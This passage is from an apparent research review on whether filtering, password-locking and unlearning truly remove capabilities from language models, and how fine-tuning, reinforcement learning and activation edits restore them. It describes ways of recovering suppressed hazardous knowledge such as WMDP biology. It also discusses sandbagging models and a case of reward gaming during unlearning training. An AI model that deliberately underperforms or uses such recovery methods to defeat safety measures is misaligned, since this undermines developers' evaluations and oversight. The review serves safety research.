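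Partial exposure can even make reinforcement learning look more powerful. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the proportion of harder problems, those near the top of the pretraining range, and then trained every model on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations improved most, by more than 22 points, when harder problems made up 20% of pretraining. Models that saw more of the harder problems in pretraining gained less but reached higher final scores. A filtered model could likewise gain more from reinforcement learning than an unfiltered one and still score well below it, so a study of filtering needs to report both the gain and the final score.

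### The threshold moves with the training budget

All four models in the main school experiment received the same amount of reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the model with 0.1% exposure was unable to learn or needed more attempts. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between these possibilities in a different artificial world.

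In the team's text puzzles, a key opens a locked chest four times out of five. Occasionally, the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. A failed key looks the same whether or not the lock has changed. If the lock changes 5% of the time, switching tools is the better bet after two failures. The team trained small models from scratch on 9 million scripted games and controlled how often the player in those games switched in time.

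When the games showed the switch in one of every 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned it. When they showed it in one of every 232 or less often, none of 90 runs did. Training even made the models switch less often, because the key still worked most of the time and kept earning rewards. With four or eight times as much reinforcement learning, however, 15 of 20 runs at the one-in-232 level learned to switch, so the earlier failures at that level did not establish a minimum exposure.

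Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed from a single number, the expected count of groups of attempts with at least one in which the model switched tools and won. They could estimate this number from the base model before training. About 35 such groups gave a run even odds of success, though they describe that figure as specific to their world and training method. More generally, exposure and training budget trade off against each other, at least in this world.

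The outcome of a run was usually all or nothing. The team tested nine pairs of obstacles and tools. In 53 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch for all nine pairs, in 138 for none, and in 19 for some. Two runs with identical settings could have opposite outcomes, so one failed run near the threshold is poor evidence that a capability cannot be learned.

Chance also affects the results in models trained on real text. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a 1-billion-parameter model at several points during its pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the model's score on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, from about 2% to about 18%. But between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve at all, even though they differed from successful runs only in the random seed, the number that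 determines a run's random choices.

The relationship looks smoother when averaged over larger differences in pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. A model's prediction error at the end of pretraining was a good guide to its puzzle score after reinforcement learning, and longer pretraining also made the score rise faster during reinforcement learning. However, these models differed in the total amount of data they were pretrained on, whereas a filter removes only one subject.

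### Several traces in competition

In the school experiment, reinforcement learning had only one trace to strengthen. Models usually learn several ways of doing a task from real pretraining data, and reinforcement learning may favor one at the expense of the rest. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) studied this by training models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included up to three collections of worked problems with recognizable formats. Solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are short programs, with a different style in each collection, while solutions in OpenMathInstruct2 are written in ordinary prose.

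After pretraining on all three, the 150-million-parameter model answered in a mixture of formats. The team then used reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, rewarding only correct answers. Within one pass through the problems, almost every answer was in the TinyGSM format. Accuracy rose most during this shift, but pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of training.

The winning format was usually the one with the highest initial accuracy, but there were exceptions. In one mixture, 62% of the model's answers initially used the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% used TinyGSM's, yet TinyGSM won. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial split was similar, but OpenMathInstruct1 won even though its answers were less accurate, and overall accuracy fell. The winning format also depended on model size. The 1-billion-parameter model, trained on the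 same three collections, settled on prose, which was initially its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM.

A developer therefore cannot tell from a base model's usual answers which behavior reinforcement learning will strengthen. A rare behavior may take over, or a more common one may crowd it out, as the key crowded out the hammer. But each collection in Zhao and colleagues' mixtures contained millions of examples, so even the rarest format was far more common than a trace left after filtering. Their results concern competition between well-learned behaviors and don't establish a minimum exposure.

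What a model sees in pretraining can affect its performance more than the reinforcement learning that follows. One experiment tested 1-billion-parameter models on MATH-500, a set of harder competition-style problems, before and after reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The model whose only worked problems came from TinyGSM rose from 4.8% to 9.6%. A model that had also seen OpenMathInstruct2, which includes problems similar to those in the test, rose from 33.4% to 43.6%. Practice on the easier GSM8K problems helped both models but did not make up for the missing pretraining material. Neither model practiced on the harder problems, and doing so might have narrowed the gap.

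### Why 1% is not a safety limit

Zhang and colleagues' percentages are fractions of the entire corpus, whereas a filter's residual share is the fraction of a subject's original material that remains. Their result therefore doesn't translate directly into a limit on the residual share, such as 1%, or a more cautious 0.1%.

Suppose a subject makes up 0.5% of a corpus and a filter removes 98% of the text on that subject. The remaining 2% is only 0.01% of the original corpus, a tenth of the level at which the school experiment failed. The filter would seem to have left too much if we compared the 2% with the 1% threshold, but very little if we compared the 0.01%.

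Comparing absolute amounts of text supports the opposite conclusion. If that corpus has a trillion tokens, 0.01% of it is 100 million tokens, the same amount that was enough for Zhang and colleagues' model (1% of 10 billion). They used only one corpus size, so their experiment cannot show whether the share or the amount matters. Experiments that thin out chess games and web text, described later, measure the effect of the remaining share more directly.

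Even for arithmetic, the threshold is imprecise because the team tested nothing between 0.1% and 1%. The change could be sudden or gradual anywhere in that range. Judging by the other experiments, the threshold would probably also shift with the content of the examples and the training budget.

Several features of the design made recovery easier than it would be for hazardous knowledge. Most importantly, both contexts used the same arithmetic, so a model that had mastered zoo problems already had nearly everything it needed for school problems. A hazardous subject also depends on its own facts, which a model cannot learn by practicing shared methods.

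The seeds were also unusually clean, because every school problem in the corpus came with a complete and correct solution, in the same form as the problems the model later practiced. Text that gets past a filter is more likely to consist of passing mentions, partial explanations and mistakes. A thousand such fragments may teach less than a handful of worked examples, or they may include the one explanation that matters, so we can't tell how much a model would learn from the percentage alone.

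The rewards were also exact, because the program had the answer to every problem. It could grade intermediate steps too, and when Zhang and colleagues added those grades to the reward, pass@1 on the hardest problems improved by a further 4–5%. Many real tasks have no such checker. A wrong or incomplete checker would reward some failures and miss some successes, which matters most when successes are rare.

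Other features made recovery harder. The model was very small and was trained only on arithmetic problems, so once the school problems were removed, it had no other way to learn what a high school was or how schools add up to a total. Web data contains the vocabulary of almost any subject, in news, fiction and neighboring sciences, along with many examples of one method carrying over to another field. A large model trained on that data might therefore need fewer direct examples than the small model did. A 1% residual share could be harmless for a subject made of isolated facts but far too much for a skill that neighboring subjects already teach.

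## Recovering a hidden skill from a few examples

The models in the school experiment struggled when pretraining had taught them too little of a skill. Other research studies models that have learned a skill completely but do not show it. Researchers have often brought out such hidden skills, a process called elicitation, with a handful of examples or even one. A filtered model may have no complete skill to bring out, so these results may be weaker evidence against filtering than they can seem.

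### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid skills in models, so they knew the skills were there. They trained the models to solve problems well if the prompt contained a password and badly if it did not. The poor answers usually came from a much smaller model, so they were real attempts that mostly failed. They also trained the models to give poor answers after wrong passwords, so that other unusual text would not unlock the skill.

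The model's score with the password shows what it can do, which gives every recovery method a known target. Suppose a model solves 45% of problems with the password and 5% without it. If further training raises the score without the password to 41%, it has recovered 36 of the 40 missing percentage points, or 90%.

Only prompts containing text very similar to the password raised the models' scores. Correct examples in the prompt did not help, and neither did simple jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

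### One demonstration can be enough

The team then trained the locked models, which had about 7 billion parameters, on demonstrations (problems with good answers) without using the password. They tested the models on new problems.

| Task | Demonstrations needed | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | One to four | Close to the level with the password |
| Competition mathematics | One to four | Close to the level with the password |
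| Explaining bugs in code | A few | Clearly below the level with the password |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | A few hundred | Close to the level with the password |

For the three tasks that require a long answer, 512 demonstrations worked little better than four, and one was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU probably needed more demonstrations because each one provides so little information. The correct choice among four options provides at most two bits, while a worked solution shows how to approach a whole problem.

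The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked models surpassed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their hidden skill level, regardless of the number of answers. The researchers note that this weakens safety tests in which a developer trains a new model on an older one's answers, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

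Good demonstrations can also fail to restore a skill fully if the model cannot imitate them well. The model that explained bugs had acquired its hidden skill partly through a form of reinforcement learning. Reference explanations never fully restored the model's skill, but explanations from the strong model it had originally learned to imitate did.

Examples from one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and examples at one level of difficulty restored it at other levels. In a model locked on both mathematics and programming, examples from one also improved performance in the other. Transfer between subjects on MMLU was less consistent. Giving each subject its own password did not prevent transfer, although it made the locks weaker to begin with.

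In one variation, the language and notation of a problem replaced the password. The model learned to solve mathematics problems well in English and badly in Spanish with plain-text formulas. After training on a few correct Spanish solutions, it could solve other Spanish problems, even though the locking data had contained no correct solutions in that form.

### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

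Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to recover the skills using only a checker that marked answers right or wrong. One of their methods, expert iteration, has the model write many answers, trains it on the correct ones, and repeats the process with the updated model.

Success depended on the quality of the locked model's default answers, which the team varied by having it imitate weaker or stronger models. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and explaining bugs when the default answers were good enough. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model, because that model rarely produced correct solutions. Training could not recover the skill when the default answers were random tokens, because there was almost nothing to reinforce.

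Even then, the model had the complete skill, and the password would have brought it out. A failed run of reinforcement learning therefore does not show that a skill is missing. After training on a few demonstrations of only moderate quality, the models usually reached high scores in fewer steps of reinforcement learning.

The design may have made reinforcement learning look more effective than it would be on a naturally hidden skill. The small models had learned to imitate the strong model's answers, so training could build on even their poor attempts.

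### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

Nobody had to hide a skill for a similar effect to appear in mathematics. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained several models with RLVR on one problem. It gives the wind pressure on a sail at one speed and asks what speed would produce a certain pressure on a larger sail. They compared the results with training on 1,209 problems, including this one:

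| Model | MATH-500 score before | After one problem | After 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% | 79.2% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.2% | 43.6% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.8% | 45.8% | 43.2% |

These scores are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever stage of training did best on the team's benchmarks. The gain for the smaller mathematics model is still far too large for that choice to explain.

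The model could already nearly solve the training problem. In 128 attempts before training, 57.8% of its answers were 12.7 miles per hour, which is correct to one decimal place. Another 6.3% were 12.8, the slightly inaccurate answer that the checker rewarded.

Much of the improvement had little to do with learning mathematics. When Wang, Yang and colleagues rewarded any answer that the grading program could read, right or wrong, the smaller mathematics model still achieved about four fifths of the gain, reaching 65.4%. When they changed the required answer to 929725, which the model had practically no chance of giving, the score still rose to 64.4%. A part of the training procedure that encourages varied output appears to produce most of that gain, perhaps by correcting the format of the answers.

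Rewarding the correct answer raised the score about 7 points more than the format reward did. Wang, Yang and colleagues take the results as evidence that the base model already had strong reasoning ability, since one problem supplies almost no new knowledge. The general-purpose Qwen model, which started from a much lower score, benefited more from the larger set.

Even with a single training problem, the model made more than 1.5 million attempts before reaching its best average score, with 1,024 attempts in each of 1,540 steps.

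### How much information does elicitation take?

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how many of a model's parameters must change to bring out a skill. It reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands can close 95% of it. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text, so most of what the model needs must already be present.

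Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead measure how much generally useful information a model absorbs from its training examples. Before the model trains on an example, they calculate how many bits it would take to encode the correct answer using the model's predictions. An answer with a probability of one in eight takes three bits, because 2³ = 8. They then subtract the average number of bits that the finished model needs for a new answer, and add up the differences:

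EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i before training on it, and L is the final model's average loss on new examples. If the losses on four examples are 5, 3, 1 and 1 bits, and L is 1 bit, the excess description length (EDL) is 4 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 6 bits.

Elicitation and teaching differ in how much information the model gains from each additional example. If the model already has the skill, it may only need to learn which of several familiar responses the task calls for. "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both reasonable replies to "What is 2 + 2?", and one example can show which is wanted. Later examples then add less. If the model lacks several parts of the skill, the information gained per example can rise at first, because the model cannot generalize until it has learned enough of them.

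Donoway and colleagues summarize experiments in which first teaching a model multiplication in another notation cut the information needed for a new task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, also finds that eliciting an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably well. So far, the theory covers training on given answers, and Donoway and colleagues say extending it to reinforcement learning will take further work.

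### A masked skill and a missing one

Suppose a model can decode Morse code but has learned to answer every decoding request with gibberish. One decoded message, SOS, might be enough to change this. The example contains only the letters S and O, so if the model now decodes Q correctly, it must already have had that ability. A model with no Morse code in its training data could learn S and O from the same message but not Q, because the code is largely arbitrary. If it learned from single letters drawn at random, it would need about 100 of them on average to cover all 26.

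Password-locked models had already trained on correct answers, so the demonstrations only had to change when the models gave such answers. Their rapid recovery shows that a hidden skill is easy to restore, but it does not show that a model can recover a skill it never fully learned.

A filtered model can be anywhere between these extremes. If passing mentions taught it 20 letters, a few examples might bring out all 20, but it would still have to be taught the other six. Its score would jump, then level off below an unfiltered model's. If a few examples brought it to the unfiltered model's level, the filter would have left the skill essentially intact.

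That could happen even if the filter had missed few documents, because the model could be drawing on related subjects, much as the locked model applied methods it knew from English problems to Spanish ones.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested masking a skill from the start of training, using small models that applied sequences of simple functions to short strings of digits. Models that learned the password rule from scratch took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked after they had learned the task. Even so, a skill masked from the start is not equivalent to a filtered one, because both kinds of model had seen plenty of correct answers. Unlearning, which tries to remove a skill after a model has learned it, may also only mask the skill.

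### When failure is evidence of absence

The more reliably a method brings out hidden skills, the stronger the evidence from its failure that a skill is absent. Suppose a tester thinks a skill is equally likely to be hidden or absent. If the method brings out hidden skills 95% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the skill is present from 50% to about 5%. If the method works only half the time, a failure lowers it to 33%.

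Failed prompting is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, since prompting also failed on models with complete skills. Failed reinforcement learning is weak evidence too, partly because the cause may be technical. Greenblatt and colleagues had difficulty getting PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to work even though they knew the skills were there. Failure after training on several hundred good demonstrations is much stronger evidence, because in their main experiments this restored most or all of the hidden performance.

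If a model still fails after more demonstrations, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the skill. But success becomes harder to interpret, because enough demonstrations can teach a skill from nothing. In the Morse example, a model that decodes Q after seeing only SOS must already have known some of the code, while one that decodes Q after a complete course may have learned it from the course. Testing on material that the demonstrations neither contain nor imply helps distinguish prior knowledge from new learning.

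Testers can also try a method on a locked model of similar size with a skill in the same subject. If the method succeeds there but fails on the filtered model, the failure is stronger evidence that the filtered model lacks the skill. But a locked model may be too easy a comparison. In a post about their results, Roger and Greenblatt point out that such models are trained directly on examples of good performance, which may make the skill easier to recover than one learned by generalizing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studies models that deliberately underperform, gives a similar warning about its own successful elicitation.

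Researchers have since built locks meant to be harder to break. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes one that alters a model's internal activity as well as its answers. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) introduces another, in which the model reaches correct solutions in its written reasoning about as often as the original model but withholds them from its answers. Two training steps with two examples each were enough to get some correct solutions from models with each of the older locks in the comparison. The new lock withstood those two steps better but failed soon afterward.

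For an open-weight model, the practical question is how much data and effort it takes to restore a dangerous skill, regardless of whether training reveals the skill or teaches it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that testers who fail to elicit a skill generally have to compare their own labor and skills with other people's before treating that failure as a limit on what those people could achieve. Roger and Greenblatt add that developers must allow for tools built years after a model's release. A brief test by a small team is therefore weak evidence about what a larger group could do with the same model over several years.

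## Unlearning: removing a capability after the model has learned it

Unlearning aims to delete a skill, whereas a password lock deliberately hides it. A developer trains a finished model further until it no longer shows some unwanted knowledge, which costs far less than filtering the whole corpus and pretraining again. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suppressed capabilities almost completely with labeled examples that amounted to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. They judge success by how closely the result matches a model trained from scratch on the same corpus with the unwanted subject perfectly filtered out.

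An unlearned model once had the capability. If it scores no better than chance on a test and then recovers the capability after a little training on something else, the test missed a remaining trace of it. Tests of filtered models could miss traces in the same way.

### Raising the loss, scrambling activations, breaking circuits

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backward. Pretraining lowers the loss, which for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If a model gives "1948" a probability of 0.9 as the founding year of the World Health Organization (WHO), the loss is about 0.1. Gradient ascent adjusts the parameters to raise the loss on such text, and by the time the probability has fallen to 0.001, the loss is 6.9. Because the loss has no upper limit, this method by itself can ruin the whole model. Gradient difference therefore adds ordinary training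 on the retain domain:

L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

Training minimizes L, and α sets how strongly it protects the retain domain. Two related methods change the first term of L. Entropy maximization makes all next tokens about equally likely on unwanted text, so the output there carries no information. Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes unwanted answers less likely than they were in the original model.

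Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activity instead of its output. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with WMDP. As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. RMU picks a layer and trains the model to produce meaningless activations there whenever the text belongs to the forget domain:

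L = ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

Here h(x) is the model's activations on text x, h₀(x) is the original model's activations, u is a random direction and c is a fixed length. The first term pulls activations on unwanted text toward the random direction, so the later layers receive no useful information. The second term keeps activations on other text as they were.

RMU works very well by ordinary tests. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that it lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the biology part of WMDP from 64.4% to 29.9%, where guessing gives 25%, but lowered its score on the general test MMLU by only one point. Rathi and Radford later used RMU as a comparison for token filtering. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for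 disturbing activations without regard to which features they encode, even though hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that nobody can tell from the changed weights what the model has unlearned.

Circuit breaking, proposed in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou et al., 2024), has a more limited goal. It tries to stop a harmful answer while the model is writing it, even if someone else has supplied the opening words. Training turns the activations that accompany harmful text away from their original direction, so that the model cannot continue coherently. The method allows the knowledge to remain in the weights as long as the model cannot express it. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) soon argued that the first robustness results may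 have been too optimistic. O'Brien and colleagues have since combined circuit breaking with data filtering.

### Facts that the new data did not contain

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for removal. Imagine a world in which the WHO was founded in 1949, and a developer who trains a model there and then unlearns the date. If unlearning removes the fact, the resulting weights should not differ in any predictable way from those in our world. In symbols,

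I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure, Y is the true answer, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another and apply unlearning to all of them. Then they retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth.

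Suppose the retraining data includes the year of the first Moon landing, and afterward the model correctly dates the founding of the WHO. The retraining data did not contain the WHO date, and it cannot be inferred from the year of the Moon landing, so it must have stayed in the weights. Unlearning had suppressed the model's output of dates in general, and retraining reversed that suppression for all of them at once.

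The argument fails if the model can guess the answers or learn them indirectly. To check this, the team invented people with random birth years, retrained a model that had never seen them on some of these people, and tested it on the rest. It scored at most 31.2% on a four-option test, where random guessing would score 25%, so training on some birth years taught it almost nothing about the others.

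The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The model had learned the facts in pretraining, and they covered twentieth-century events, MMLU questions and WMDP questions with little overlap. In every case, retraining brought the unlearned model to at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining.

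This ratio somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 80%, then 88% of that is 70.4%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores leaves 45.4 of 55 points, or 83%, so most of the information still survived. Retraining brought back most of the dates even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain domain dropped to 25%.

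The results differed when the team taught the model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers held recovery below 35%, barely above the score of the model that had never learned them, though RMU failed here too. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They tried only one such dataset, but the result is a reason for caution about tests that teach a model new facts and then measure how well it forgets them.

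Failure to recover a fact is weaker evidence about whether the model still holds it than success is. A model could hide each fact in a different place, so that uncovering some would not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to build a hard case of this kind by training a model to conceal some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Accuracy on the concealed birthdays rose from 35% after unlearning to 83% after retraining, so the test worked on at least one selective form of hiding.

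However, the method cannot test whether a skill has been removed. Training a model on four fifths of a set of programming exercises would teach it to solve many of the rest, even if it had never known how to program. This is a serious gap, because reinforcement learning seems best suited to rebuilding methods and procedures.

### Recovery through loosely related text

Łucki and colleagues trained unlearned models on a little text from the retain domain, which excludes the knowledge being tested. They compared RMU and NPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to teach a model to refuse requests. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology part of WMDP.

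| Protection | Score with protection | Score after training on unrelated text | Share of lost performance regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

All three models recovered fully when trained on more of the same text. The NPO model recovered least from the small amount, but NPO had also lowered its MMLU score by six points. RMU, the most effective unlearning method by ordinary tests, was easier to reverse than plain refusal training.

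The team also recovered knowledge without any training. They compared the activations of the original and unlearned models, then removed the difference while the unlearned model ran. The RMU model's score rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. Since this changed no weights, the knowledge must have been intact. The same procedure restored about 45% of the lost performance for NPO and 62% for DPO.

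Another of their methods tries to read answers directly from a model's intermediate layers. It raised the refusal-trained model's score to 48.2% but the RMU model's to only 31.8%. A tester who relied on it alone would have concluded that RMU had removed the knowledge.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied how closely the new text has to relate to what the model lost. In one experiment, they trained a Llama model on the Harry Potter novels and related text, then made it unlearn them. When asked which character campaigns for house-elf rights, the model answered "Emily." They then trained it on passages from the books, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger." After this training, the model answered "Hermione Granger" again.

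Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with invented authors, training on questions about some of an author's books and testing for the title of another. In both experiments, the model recovered the missing name in more than 70% of cases after light unlearning. Heavier unlearning made recovery harder, and more training on the related text sometimes reduced recovery. They also found that training on public, general articles about medicine could restore some answers on WMDP subjects.

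Researchers disagree about why such text works. Hu and colleagues emphasize its related subject matter, whereas *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that topic plays a limited role and that shared sentence structure is the main cause. If the unlearning texts all share one structure, the model may learn to suppress answers with that structure, and new text with the same structure can undo that suppression. Varying the structure during unlearning made recovery harder and sped up forgetting. If this is right, a developer cannot judge a dataset's risk from its topic alone.

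Many unlearning methods share this weakness. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods and released 64 models for others to study. According to Łucki and colleagues' summary, all eight methods were vulnerable, though to different degrees. Che and colleagues write that even defenses designed to withstand changes to the weights are easy to undo.

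None of these recoveries relied on reinforcement learning. A model whose activations turn to noise on a subject might never produce a correct answer to reinforce, even though it still has all the knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models, which gave random tokens by default, were similar. Reinforcement learning could therefore fail to restore an unlearned capability that ordinary training on text could recover quickly.

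### Two models with the same behavior

Unlearning methods mostly try to change what a model does. Lee and colleagues asked what would happen if a method did this perfectly. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and a second model, called the oracle, on the English text alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's probabilities for the next token, on Korean text as well as English, until the two behaved almost identically.

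When the team then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the oracle in the same way, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. A parallel experiment that removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction gave the same result. Training a model to match the oracle's outputs had therefore left the old capability in its weights, and comparing the models' ordinary answers would not have revealed it.

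The third model suggests a remedy, which is to apply ordinary unlearning and then use distillation to train a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs. If those outputs reveal almost nothing about the forget domain, the fresh model, like a filtered one, has little to learn the unwanted capability from. Lee and colleagues found that fresh models trained this way relearned Korean and multiplication much more slowly than the unlearned models they were distilled from, and in some cases nearly as slowly as models trained on perfectly filtered data.

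Because training a new model from scratch is expensive, the team also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

θ stands for the weights, N is random noise and β sets its scale. The model is unchanged at α = 0, and little of it remains as α approaches 1. The damaged model then learns from the unlearned one until it regains its general ability. Increasing the damage gave more protection but required more training to repair the model. At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of perfect filtering with 60–80% of the computing power.

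That reduces computation modestly, although the developer also avoids labeling the corpus. The result also depends on the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the operations it should have forgotten, and distillation from it worked less well than from a better teacher.

The evidence for realistic models is weaker. On WMDP, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method slowed relearning but lowered the model's MMLU score by about 4.9%, and some competing methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used text equal to 0.015% of the original corpus. They expect a developer with more data and computing power to do better, but their experiments do not show this. Even at its best, the method only slows relearning to the pace of a filtered model, which can also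 learn the subject if trained on enough relevant text.

### Reinventing Dijkstra's algorithm

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to remove a famous algorithm from a model. They then gave the model a problem that the algorithm solves and checked whether it could reinvent the method. This comes close to testing whether a model can derive a missing capability from related knowledge, provided that unlearning really removed the algorithm.

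The April 2026 version covers ten algorithms, removed one at a time from three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The unlearning used GRPO. Another language model judged each answer and rewarded it only if it was readable, revealed nothing about the algorithm and contained no invented names. The conditions on readability and invented names were necessary because early versions of the model earned rewards by writing gibberish or by attributing the method to a nonexistent "Voros algorithm." Initially, almost every answer revealed the algorithm and scored zero, which gave GRPO almost no differences in reward to learn from. The team therefore first trained the models on examples of not knowing the algorithm. After unlearning, the models revealed nothing about the algorithm in 96–100% of test answers on average.

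To count as a success, a program had to give correct results within a time limit that ruled out slower methods. The model could revise its program over many rounds, and after each failure a second copy of the model diagnosed what had gone wrong. Some prompts contained only the problem, some added a general idea, and some described the algorithm step by step. The strongest model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained to reason at length, succeeded at these rates:

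| Algorithm | Purpose | No hint | General idea | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray code | Ordering binary strings so that neighbors differ in one digit | 70.3% | 60.9% | 100% |
| Euclid | Greatest common divisor | 64.8% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Floyd–Warshall | Shortest paths between all pairs of points | 44.5% | 80.5% | 100% |
| Dijkstra | Shortest paths from one point | 22.7% | 83.6% | 98.4% |
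| Bellman–Ford | The same, allowing negative lengths | 15.6% | 64.8% | 92.2% |
| Moore vote | Majority item in a list | 0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Prim | Cheapest network joining all points | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Manacher | Longest palindrome in a text | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt | Finding a phrase in a text | 0% | 10.2% | 18.0% |
| Strassen | Fast matrix multiplication | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Its averages across the ten algorithms were 21.8%, 48.5% and 80.9%. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral model averaged 3.9%, 15.6% and 26.5%, and a Qwen3 model without the long reasoning averaged 0.2%, 9.2% and 30.6%. Only the first figure for each model measures unaided reinvention. The step-by-step prompts describe the method, so success with them mainly shows that the model can turn a description into a program.

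Feedback made a large difference. Without a second copy of the strongest model to diagnose failures, its unaided average fell to 9.5%, because its attempts grew shorter and it sometimes gave up. With diagnoses from a much stronger model, the average rose to 34.8%. The stronger model presumably knew the algorithms, so this increase may partly reflect outside help.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to cases in which the strongest model had never succeeded. The model trained on the test problem itself, and a correct program earned more reward the faster it ran. They report five cases:

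- For Moore vote without a hint and Manacher with the general idea, the model wrote no correct program before or after training.
- For Knuth–Morris–Pratt without a hint and Prim with the general idea, it was already writing correct but slow programs, and training made them 15–20% faster.
- For Strassen with step-by-step instructions, it went from no correct programs to success on five of eight versions of the problem.

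Reinforcement learning thus overcame complete failure only when the prompt already contained the algorithm. Zhao, Luo and colleagues conclude that training amplified promising attempts that appear only when hints have narrowed the search, rather than creating new reasoning ability. But the Strassen training stopped after at most 30 steps, whereas Sun and colleagues' model plateaued for about 450 steps before mastering its puzzles. Longer training, or partial credit for wrong programs, might have achieved more.

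It is harder to tell whether the model invented or remembered the algorithms it produced without help. One successful attempt at Dijkstra's algorithm looks like a search, because the model tried several ways to improve on Bellman–Ford that were too slow or gave wrong answers before reaching the right method in the eleventh round. The model also had plenty of related knowledge, because each experiment removed only one algorithm. For example, Prim's algorithm repeatedly adds the point nearest to the network built so far, and Dijkstra's repeatedly picks the point nearest to the start, so getting from one to the other takes only a small change.

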